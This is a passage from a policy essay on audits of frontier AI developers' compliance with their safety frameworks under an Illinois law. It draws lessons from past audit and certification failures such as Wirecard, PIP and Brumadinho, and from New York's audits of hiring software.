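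Official guidance could narrow these disagreements, but it may come late. The state's emergency management agency must publish its first annual report by 1 January 2029 and can use it to recommend changes to the Act. Many of the first audit reports will probably come out after that date.

### Four kinds of opinion

The Illinois Act doesn't prescribe a form of opinion. Accountants use four forms, which an AI auditor could adapt. The choice depends on whether the auditor found a material problem or could not get enough evidence, and on whether the effects are *pervasive*, meaning they undermine the whole subject rather than one part of it.

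| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Illustrative sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or clean | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material deviation | "In our opinion, Marlow complied, in all material respects, with its frontier AI framework during 2028." |
| Qualified | There is a material problem or a gap in the evidence, but it is not pervasive | "In our opinion, except for releasing one model in May without the required biological test, Marlow complied, in all material respects, with its framework during 2028." |
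| Adverse | Deviations are material and pervasive | "In our opinion, because it released five of eight models without the required tests, Marlow did not comply with its framework during 2028." |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the possible effects are pervasive | "Because Marlow did not give us its filter logs, we could not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion, and we do not express one." |

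A qualified opinion lets the auditor report one serious failure without implying that the developer ignored its whole framework. But the phrase "except for" can make the failure sound minor. If the untested model in May was Marlow's most capable, and Marlow's framework exists mainly to control such models, the auditor could reasonably call the failure pervasive and give an adverse opinion. By contrast, American auditors reporting on a company's financial controls must give an adverse opinion if they find even one material weakness.

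The Illinois wording appears to allow something like a qualified opinion. Substantial compliance and material deviation are separate items, so an auditor could write that Marlow substantially complied and then describe a material deviation. A developer would prefer to quote only the first part. The auditor could make selective quotation harder by putting both findings in the same sentence.

### What the developer may remove

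The developer must publish the auditor's report with a high-level summary of the findings. It may redact the report on the same grounds that SB 53 allows for redacting a framework, such as protecting trade secrets and public safety, but not to avoid embarrassment. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

Suppose the auditor writes that Marlow's filter did not run on a particular contractor platform from 3 March to 9 June. Marlow could reasonably remove the platform's name and explain that it would help attackers. If Marlow removed the whole sentence, citing "cybersecurity", readers would not learn that the filter had failed, although attackers could do little with the dates of a fault that Marlow had already fixed.

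State officials see the same redactions as the public. Under the Act, the developer sends the emergency management agency and the attorney general "a copy of the redacted report", and the access they can request is also "with redactions". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the duty this way, while Cooley refers more loosely to providing "the audit report". The legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports or auditors' working papers, because it exempted any in the state's possession from public-records requests. The attorney general would probably need a subpoena or a lawsuit to get them.

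The auditor may not be free to supply missing information, because the developer can impose confidentiality requirements. The 2025 draft of SB 53 would have barred developers from using contracts to keep firms that help assess catastrophic risk from reporting violations to the attorney general. Illinois protects certain employees who report violations, but not audit firms.

The draft also required the auditor to write the summary, which had to "fairly present, in all material respects" the outcome. In Illinois the developer publishes the summary and can presumably write it. An audit contract could have the auditor write the summary and let the auditor add a signed note on whether the redactions change the meaning of any finding.

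### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term *expectation gap* for the difference between what the public thinks an audit establishes and what auditors believe they are responsible for. A reader may take a clean opinion on Marlow's compliance to mean that its models are safe, but the Illinois audit does not cover whether they are. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls that audit "relatively modest". Desai warns that customers could mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement of the system.

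There is evidence that adding a paragraph on what the auditor did and did not do helps little. Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012), in *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*, gave German auditors, financial analysts and students a summary of a company's accounts. Some participants also received a full audit report that explained the responsibilities of management and the auditor, while others received only the auditor's opinion. The explanations did not reduce the disagreement between auditors and readers about what the auditor was responsible for.

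The participants were reading about ordinary accounts, so the result may not apply exactly to AI safety. It still suggests that auditors should put the audit's main limit in the opinion itself. An auditor could write, "Marlow followed its own safety rules in 2028; we did not assess whether those rules are strict enough." The title could also be "Report on compliance with Marlow's framework" instead of "Safety audit". If Marlow then advertised that auditors had found its models safe, the attorney general could sue it for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

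### Who will use the report

Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, but it expects good audits to reduce the risk of an inquiry. The Illinois Act gives private citizens no new right to sue but leaves their rights under other laws intact. A person injured after Marlow ignored an auditor's recommendation could therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the report to show that Marlow knew about the problem. Marlow could offer a clean report as evidence that it took care, but a court would not have to accept it as proof of that.

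Besides insurers, customers such as hospitals and banks could rely on the findings, for example by requiring a clean opinion in their contracts with a developer. Such contracts would put more pressure on the auditor. If an adverse opinion let customers cancel $500 million of contracts, the developer would strongly dispute a word like "pervasive".

Developers may want to use legal privilege to keep some audit material private. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. Neither would let a developer withhold findings it must publish, and the auditor's own papers may also have to be disclosed. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for a financial auditor's working papers on a client's taxes, because the auditor owes a duty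 to the public as well as the client.

A developer could still ask its lawyers to run a confidential review before the audit and then decline to share their memo. It would have a legitimate reason, because many American courts hold that sharing a privileged memo with an outside auditor waives attorney-client privilege. But the memo might be the best evidence of how staff understood an ambiguous commitment. The Illinois rule on auditors' access does not mention privilege. If the developer withheld the memo and no other evidence could replace it, the auditor should qualify the opinion.

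### Who is liable if the report is wrong

A developer that lied to its auditor might be liable in Illinois, since the ban on misleading statements about compliance is not limited to public statements. But the Act sets no fines for auditors, even those that knowingly sign false reports.

The 2025 draft of SB 53 would have fined auditors up to $10,000 per violation for knowingly including a material misrepresentation or omitting a material fact in the report or the summary. That maximum is 1% of a $1 million audit fee and 0.1% of the $10 million cap in SB 1047. An auditor who carelessly missed a disabled filter would not have been fined, because the ban covered only knowing misconduct. Legislators dropped the clause along with the audit requirement.

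Under ordinary law, a developer could sue its auditor for breach of contract or negligence, though its case would be weak if it had hidden the problem itself. Other people who relied on the report would find it harder to recover money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for negligence to an indefinite class of readers. An Illinois statute generally lets someone other than the client sue a licensed accountant only for fraud or intentional misconduct, or if the accountant knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence that person. A specialist evaluator without an accounting licence could not rely on that statute, so two firms that made the same mistake might face different claims.

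People who suffer physical injuries may have a better chance of suing an auditor successfully. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had endorsed them with its seal of approval. A victim of an AI-assisted attack could make a similar argument against an auditor, but would have to show that the audit was careless and that a better one would have prevented the injury. An auditor that had checked only compliance would reply that it never endorsed the model's safety.

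## Clean opinions and certificates that preceded failures

Auditors and certifiers in older industries have signed off on companies that collapsed soon afterwards or that had been deceiving the public for years. Enron is the best-known American example, because its collapse led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In six later cases from accounting, engineering, medicine, privacy and factory safety, the checks failed for different reasons.

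### Wirecard's missing cash

EY audited the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, against international accounting standards. It gave them clean opinions for more than a decade, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). Much of Wirecard's profit supposedly came from partner companies in Asia, and Wirecard said it held the money in trust accounts there.

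The Financial Times later reported that for about three years EY did not confirm the balance with the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of this cash. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee.

The Financial Times published evidence of fake business at Wirecard in 2019. Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG for a special review, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the company's profit. In June, two banks in the Philippines said that the documents recording Wirecard's accounts with them were false. EY refused to sign the 2019 financial statements, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days, with €1.9 billion missing.

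Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the 2016, 2017 and 2018 audits. It fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new clients "of public interest", but let it keep existing ones, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. EY also lost large clients, including Commerzbank, which may well have cost it more than the fine.

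Investors are still trying to recover their losses from EY. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ended a model case against the firm, ruling it inadmissible, and investors' lawyers want to resume the individual lawsuits that had been on hold (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard*, 2026). In the criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, the judges have said his claim to be a victim of the fraud is baseless (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess*). They plan to give their verdict on 14 January 2027 (dpa-AFX, *Wirecard*, 2026).

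Wirecard deceived EY with false records, but EY might have discovered this years earlier by asking the bank directly. If an AI developer rents its computing power, an auditor can similarly ask the cloud provider how much the developer used and compare the answer with the developer's list of training runs.

### The gel in PIP's breast implants

The French company PIP needed a certificate to sell breast implants in Europe. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it approved the implants' design, based on a file in which PIP specified a medical silicone gel made by the American company Nusil.

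PIP started filling implants with its own unauthorised gel in October 2002. TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès pour le certificateur TÜV*. The French health products regulator found the gel when it inspected the factory in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants.

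The certificates covered PIP's procedures and a design on paper, and the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, did not have to test the implants that women received. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, TÜV Rheinland (2023) describes its role as verifying procedures, "not to test the final products", and says that criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud.

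In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules.

The French courts then had to decide whether there had been such evidence. In 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had found no fault by TÜV Rheinland, but in 2021 it decided otherwise in another case. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, upheld the finding that the certifier had failed in its duty of vigilance.

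PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year. Its staff deleted purchases of the unauthorised gel from the database but did not falsify the records for the approved gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004 and could have seen that purchases did not match production. They could also have asked the supplier how much it had delivered. Staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so the judges concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud.

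The Aix court had held the certifier responsible for harm from April 2001, a date before the fraud began. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question of compensation to a court in Lyon.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by one part alone. An AI auditor would make this error by approving a developer's testing procedure without checking that the tested model is the one customers use. European law has since addressed advance notice of inspections by requiring certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

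### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011, Facebook settled Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about who could see their data. It agreed to have an outsider assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. PwC did the first three assessments and each time found the controls "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance", according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*.

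Facebook chose the criteria for PwC's assessment of its privacy programme. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described the programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls, which PwC then tested. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, warns that such assessments can be circular, because management asserts that its programme is reasonable and the assessor relies on that assertion. She adds that the FTC's privacy cases usually involve problems the company overlooked, and that an assessor who starts from the company's own list will rarely find them.

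PwC's assessment of Facebook's privacy practices from February 2015 to February 2017 was clean, although Facebook knew during that period that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained users' data. As many as 87 million people were affected. Whether Facebook told PwC is not clear from the published version of the assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018). More than half of the assessment's 54 pages were completely redacted. The public learned how many people were affected in 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee spoke to journalists.

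FTC staff had asked about the assessments before then. In 2015 they wanted PwC to verify in detail how it had covered the companies that Facebook bought. PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, "our client", and offered to speak to the FTC. It explained that it had left out businesses that Facebook ran independently. When the staff asked about acquisitions again in 2017, PwC replied that Facebook's description of its process was consistent with the controls in PwC's report.

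PwC changed its view of Facebook's privacy controls after the scandal. In an unfinished 2019 report, it wrote that it would have found them ineffective, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. Facebook agreed that year to pay a $5 billion penalty. The FTC (2019) also required future assessors to gather and test evidence themselves instead of relying mainly on what management told them. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor.

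The first assessment under the new rules reported gaps and weaknesses, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. The rules probably helped, but any assessor would have been more careful after a $5 billion penalty.

### The Brumadinho dam

The mining company Vale stored waste behind a dam at Brumadinho in Brazil. Brazilian rules required regular declarations that the dam was stable, and TÜV Süd's Brazilian subsidiary signed one in September 2018. TÜV Süd is a separate company from TÜV Rheinland.

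A dam's safety factor is the ratio of the strength holding it up to the forces pushing it down, and a dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. Brazilian investigators say that TÜV Süd calculated a factor of 1.09 for the Brumadinho dam, when specialists recommended at least 1.3. TÜV Süd's subsidiary had also reported drainage problems in March 2018. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, TÜV Süd's employees then used new, faulty calculation methods to declare the dam safe.

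The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people. Brazilian prosecutors say that Vale had earlier replaced a consultant that would not accept a low safety factor. In an email that investigators released, a TÜV Süd engineer predicted that the dam would fail the test and that Vale would press the firm on whether it would sign anyway. If these accounts are right, the certifier had the evidence it needed but did not act independently of Vale.

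TÜV Süd denies legal responsibility, and the courts have not settled the matter. A criminal trial of Vale and TÜV Süd employees opened in Brazil in February 2026, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). In a civil case in Munich, the court plans to hear technical experts and witnesses, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, the claimants' lawyers.

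An AI auditor could face similar pressure over a misuse filter. If the developer's limit is a 2% failure rate and the auditor measures 3%, a new way of counting attacks might bring the figure down to 1.9%. The new method might be better, but an auditor who adopts it should publish both results and say who proposed the change.

### The factory in Karachi

SA8000 is an international standard for working conditions, including health and safety. In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA issued an SA8000 certificate to Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, after a local subcontractor inspected it. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers. Many could not get out because the exits were locked and the windows had bars.

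An inspector probably could not have predicted the fire, which a Pakistani court in 2020 convicted two men of starting deliberately. But customers should have been able to rely on the certificate as evidence that workers could escape a fire, whatever its cause. Managers could have unlocked the doors for the inspection, but the bars on the windows would have been harder to hide, so the inspection was hasty at best.

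RINA issued a certificate that relied on another firm's visit. An accounting firm that signs an AI safety audit could similarly rely on a small evaluator for the tests it understands least. The accounting firm should at least watch some of the tests and ask what the evaluator didn't have time to examine.

### Silicon Valley Bank

On 24 February 2023, KPMG signed a clean opinion on the 2022 accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company. American regulators closed the bank 14 days later, on 10 March.

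The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. American accounting rules allow a bank to record bonds at cost if it intends and is able to hold them until they mature. The balance sheet therefore left out a loss of about $15 billion on these bonds, nearly as much as the company's equity of about $16 billion. Readers could find the loss in the published accounts by comparing the bonds' cost with their market value.

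Most of the deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave quickly if they doubted the bank. On 9 March, they withdrew $42 billion. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers for neglecting basic risks and its own supervisors for not forcing them to act. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors could not see these warnings because they were confidential.

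Investors sued KPMG, which defended its audit. Critics argue that the firm should have warned that the bank might not survive. But a clean opinion under rules that let banks value bonds at cost can be correct even if the bank is fragile. Similarly, a compliance opinion on a safety framework with weak thresholds can be correct even if the developer's models are unsafe.

### Causes, safeguards and warning signs

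Most of these failures had several causes. For each case, the table lists the cause it illustrates best, a safeguard, and something a reader could look for in an AI audit report.

| Cause | Case | Safeguard | Warning sign in an AI audit report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client supplied false evidence | Wirecard | Get important records directly from outsiders, such as cloud providers | All the evidence came from the developer's documents and staff |
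| The check covered procedures but not the product | PIP | Test what customers use, visit unannounced, and compare inputs with outputs | The auditor reviewed policies but tested no released model or live filter |
| The client set the questions | Facebook | Set outside minimum criteria and let the auditor add tests | The criteria are the company's own, and the auditor mentions no important omissions |
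| The checker feared losing the client | Brumadinho | Let a regulator or independent directors choose the auditor for a fixed term | The developer recently changed auditors without explanation, or the pass mark changed during the audit |
| The inspection was superficial | Ali Enterprises | Set minimum time on site and make the signing firm recheck subcontractors' work | The auditor does not specify who did the tests, where, or for how long |
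| The opinion answered a narrow question | Silicon Valley Bank | State the limit in the opinion itself and assess adequacy separately | The developer cites a compliance opinion as proof that its models are safe |

Some of these signs will be visible in the Illinois reports. The method section should show whether an audit relied only on company documents, and the signatures from successive years will show when a developer changed auditors, though not why. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

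Several warning signs together should worry a reader more than any one alone, because each can have an innocent explanation. A small audit team may have worked quickly because the developer had few models, and a company may change auditors to save money. But if a developer replaces a critical auditor, and the new one uses an easier test and gives a clean opinion, a customer or regulator should ask to see the old test's results.

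The cases also suggest that auditors should not be the only source of warnings. Journalists pursued Wirecard before EY refused to sign, a public regulator caught PIP, and a former employee of another company helped expose the problem at Facebook. A government that stopped its own inspections because companies had clean audit reports would lose one of the best ways to find out that the reports were wrong.

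### How much six failures can prove

These cases are famous because the checks failed, so they cannot show how often audits fail. In at least five of them, the company being checked paid the checker, but most companies with successful audits also pay their auditors. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat is much better evidence that this arrangement distorts results, because it compared randomly assigned groups. American inspectors' deficiency rates don't show how often audits fail either, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review based on risk.

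The same problem applies to the warning signs. Suppose 50 of 10,000 audits miss a serious failure, and a particular sign appears in 80% of those 50 but also in 30% of the rest. The sign would then appear in 3,025 audits, of which only 40, or 1.3%, had missed a failure. That is more than twice the overall rate of 0.5%, so the sign is a good reason to ask questions but not to assume that an audit is wrong.

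The list also leaves out failures that audits prevented. If an auditor persuades a developer to repeat a test before releasing a model, the public may never hear about it. Some refusals to certify do become public. In the months after the Brumadinho collapse, Brazil's mining agency halted operations at dozens of dams that lacked a valid stability declaration. This suggests that some engineers were willing to withhold one, though the disaster may have made them stricter.

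The causes are also less certain than the table implies. Courts are still hearing evidence about Brumadinho, and French judges changed their view of the PIP certifier over several years. After a disaster, it is easy to pick out the one record that mattered and forget the thousands of ordinary ones the auditor had to read.

To estimate how often AI audits fail, an overseer would have to recheck a random sample, including audits of companies where nothing had gone wrong. Collecting a large enough sample would take years. Five developers audited once a year would produce only 25 audits in five years. If an overseer rechecked all 25 and found every one sound, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 11% of such audits are unsound.

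## Whether auditing becomes a ritual

An overseer could recheck 25 AI audits and find them all sound without learning whether they had made any model safer. Brundage and colleagues, who support frontier AI audits, warn that the practice could become a "checkbox exercise". The best-known account of how that happens is *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997) by Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics.

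### Power's argument

Power wrote mainly about Britain, where governments from the 1980s gave hospitals, schools and universities more freedom to run themselves but still wanted central control. Audits seemed to offer both, because a ministry could leave managers alone and have somebody check their records.

Audits kept spreading even though financial auditors regularly missed frauds and collapses. Power attributed this to people valuing having an audit, almost regardless of what the auditor does. He wrote in a 1994 essay, quoted in Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* (2007), that the "fact of audit" reduces anxiety. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an audit worked, so a scandal tends to produce calls for more auditing. Power even thought the expectation gap suited both auditors, who charge fees that match the public's high hopes, and regulators, who look as if they are in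 control.

Auditors can't watch a lecturer or a nurse all year, so they check the organisation's own system for monitoring staff. Managers then build records, committees and indicators for the auditors to inspect. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, describes organisations that change themselves to be "made auditable". A university can prove that it collects student questionnaires much more easily than it can prove that students learned.

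Power predicted two ways auditing could go wrong, and *Decoupling managerial audit* (Kitchener, Kirkpatrick and Whipp, 1999) assessed both in council-run children's homes. Under *decoupling*, the audit doesn't change the real work, so a manager would keep the files in order while staff looked after the children as before. Under *colonisation*, the audit reshapes the work, so staff would spend the evening writing up the care log because inspectors read it.

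Closer inspection can expose decoupling, but it may worsen colonisation by giving staff more reason to focus on satisfying the inspector.

### The same steps at an AI developer

Suppose Marlow, the imaginary developer, has 40 people on its safety team and 60 commitments in its framework. If each commitment takes four hours a week to document, the records take 240 hours a week, or six people working full time. Those six are 15% of the team, but the loss is larger than 15% of its output if they include the few who can design a test for biological weapons capability. Marlow could hire clerks to write the records, but they would have to describe the work second-hand, which is how decoupling starts.

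Next, commitments that are easy to check crowd out those that are hard to check. Stelling and colleagues' scores for twelve published frameworks show where this effect would be strongest. A framework that combined the best existing clauses would score 75% on governance, such as who decides and who reports to the board, but only 39% on risk analysis. Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

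Audits did not cause this pattern, because these companies wrote their frameworks before anyone audited them. But an auditor today will find plenty to test about committees and very little about the search for new dangers. A manager who wants a clean opinion has a reason to move researchers from open-ended exploration, which has no deadline or pass mark, to the scheduled tests. The lawyers' incentive to make promises vaguer adds to the problem.

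Finally, the clean opinion becomes a reason not to look further. Marlow's board might cancel an internal review, its insurer might renew the policy without sending an engineer, and state officials might concentrate on developers with worse reports. Each decision would be reasonable, since the auditor has already looked. But if the audit and the three other checks each had an independent 50% chance of catching a serious weakness, all four would miss it one time in 16, while the audit alone would miss it half the time. EY's clean opinions on Wirecard probably reassured people in much the same way.

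### The certificates AI companies already hold

Some AI companies already pay outside certifiers to check their internal controls. Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for this purpose, and Amazon's cloud business holds one for several of its AI services. To get the certificate, a company needs an AI policy, people with assigned responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks and effects on the public, internal audits and regular management reviews. The certifier examines these arrangements and normally returns every year.

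The company chooses which activities the certificate covers, and the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities. A hospital that buys an AI service can reasonably infer from the certificate that somebody at the supplier is responsible for assessing risks, but not that the assessments are good.

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. For almost a year, starting four months later, its biological weapons filters did not run on its contractors' platforms. The certifier had not promised to test those filters, so this was not a failure of the certificate. But a customer who took the certificate as evidence that the filters were running there would have been wrong.

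### Power's critics

Josephine Maltby, an accounting scholar, argues that Power criticised auditing without defining it. He treated financial, medical and environmental audits as versions of one idea, and she mocks this by adding to the list a Scottish school project in which children audit their snacks. Her objection matters for AI because attacking a live filter 500 times and counting signatures on a training register could both be called audits, but Power's argument applies much better to counting signatures.

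Power's evidence is also thin. Maltby cites a comparison of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues, who found that the role of audit had declined. They called Power's theory "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that he had picked cases where audits had already multiplied. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) lists this among the criticisms of his work, along with its focus on Britain and its lack of a mechanism. He offers his later model of the audit trail as an answer. The model helps explain why people who dislike audits keep producing records for them, but it can't show how often audits do harm.

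Maltby's harshest charge is that the complaints about auditing come from professionals, in "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". She points out that Power leaves out the people who would gain from better audits, such as employees and creditors. In 1997, for example, an audit that Nike commissioned from Ernst & Young found lethal dangers for workers at a factory in Vietnam. Maltby is right that experts dislike scrutiny, but they can still be correct that a form is useless.

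By 2019 Power had softened his view. He argued that auditing involves trade-offs and is not inherently harmful, because an audit trail can also make a value visible inside an organisation when it otherwise would not be.

The way AI is developed supports that later view. Engineers make many safety decisions quickly and informally, and recording a decision forces someone to take responsibility for it. If a named person had been required to sign such decisions and give reasons, OpenAI might still have let its agents' run continue after the June alert, but someone would have had to consider whether they were willing to answer for that choice.

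Records also give whistleblowers and regulators something to compare. If the framework requires dated test results, an employee who claims that Marlow skipped a test can point to a missing or false entry as proof. Without that requirement, the employee has little proof. California's allegation that OpenAI disclosed only some of its incidents rests on such a comparison.

Both replies work best for records that staff create in the course of their work, such as system logs and release approvals. They work much less well for documents that staff write afterwards for the auditor, which also take the most time. An auditor who relies on the work records wherever possible would take up less of the Marlow safety team's time and get better evidence.

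### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of compulsory AI audits, because both academics and a government auditor have checked its results. Since July 2023, employers that rely on software to score or screen job applicants have had to have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is their rate divided by the men's, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does.

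In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without a public report might not use the software the law covers, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might have a report it had not published. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the term it uses for this uncertainty. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

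Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But people who work in the audit industry told researchers that many hiring tools fall below that line, and several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These clients had good reason not to publish a low ratio, because it is evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the maximum fine for not publishing, $1,500 a day or $547,500 a year.

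The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, and their sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the 5% publication rate may not hold for the whole city. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of more than a year that found only 116 audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. So many applicants' sex or race was missing from the data that tools with good ratios could often have fallen below 0.8 if the data had been complete. Some employers and auditors replaced each old report with the new one, so readers could not compare years.

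The New York State Comptroller then reviewed how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025, and in December 2025 called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department in charge. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

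Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city had taken those 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. It had therefore checked only employers that had already published something. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Citing limited resources, it declined to create a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints.

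The law did lead some employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Nobody has shown whether applicants benefited. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

Illinois avoids some of New York's problems because it covers so few companies.

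| | Hiring software in New York City | Frontier developers in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Each employer judges whether its software counts | Computing power and revenue decide, and large developers must file with the state |
| What a missing report means | Possibly nothing | Once the report is due, probably a violation |
| Benchmark | A standard ratio with no pass mark | The developer's framework and the Act's disclosure rules |
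| Where the report goes | The employer's website | The public and two state offices, with redactions |
| Whether outsiders can recheck it | Partly, from the published rates | Barely, because the evidence is confidential |

Null compliance could still recur within an audit. A developer can decide that a safeguard does not apply to a particular model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, and a reader who finds no mention of the safeguard cannot tell whether the company considered it. Auditors who already list the commitments they could not test could also list those the developer treated as inapplicable, and why.

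Illinois officials will have few reports to read, but that will not help much if they lack the expertise to judge them. New York's department had only 32 audits to review, and it rarely consulted the specialists available in the city's technology office.

### Signs that an audit is working

The easiest way to check whether an audit has become a ritual is to look at its adverse findings. Most of Marlow's controls will be new in 2028, so a first report that finds nothing wrong with 60 commitments should make readers suspicious. A report full of failures isn't necessarily better, because an auditor can fill it with trivial ones such as late forms. The rate of findings is most informative when somebody rechecks a sample, as the Comptroller did in New York.

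Readers can look for changed decisions by comparing consecutive annual reports. If the 2028 auditor recommended running the misuse filter on every access route, the 2029 report should state whether Marlow did it and when. Changes that lose the company money or customers are more convincing than a revised policy document. Marlow might have already planned the change, so the auditor should also record what the company intended before the finding.

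Delayed releases take longer to interpret. Suppose checks before release ought to find a serious problem in 5% of models, and Marlow releases 12 models a year. The chance of a year with no delays is about 54%, so readers can learn almost nothing from one such year. The chance of five in a row, with 60 releases, is below 5%. That record would suggest that either Marlow's models have unusually few serious problems or its checks aren't stopping anything. Companies also delay models for commercial reasons, but an auditor with access to the release records could distinguish those delays from the ones caused by safety checks.

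An auditor's resignation may be the most informative sign, because the firm gives up its fee. It is also the easiest for a developer to hide, because Illinois does not require developers to disclose a change of auditor, as American public companies must. A developer could hire a second firm and publish only that firm's report. Alternatively, it could agree in the audit contract to let a departing auditor publish its reasons. Without that agreement, a late report or an unfamiliar signature might be the only sign that an auditor had resigned.
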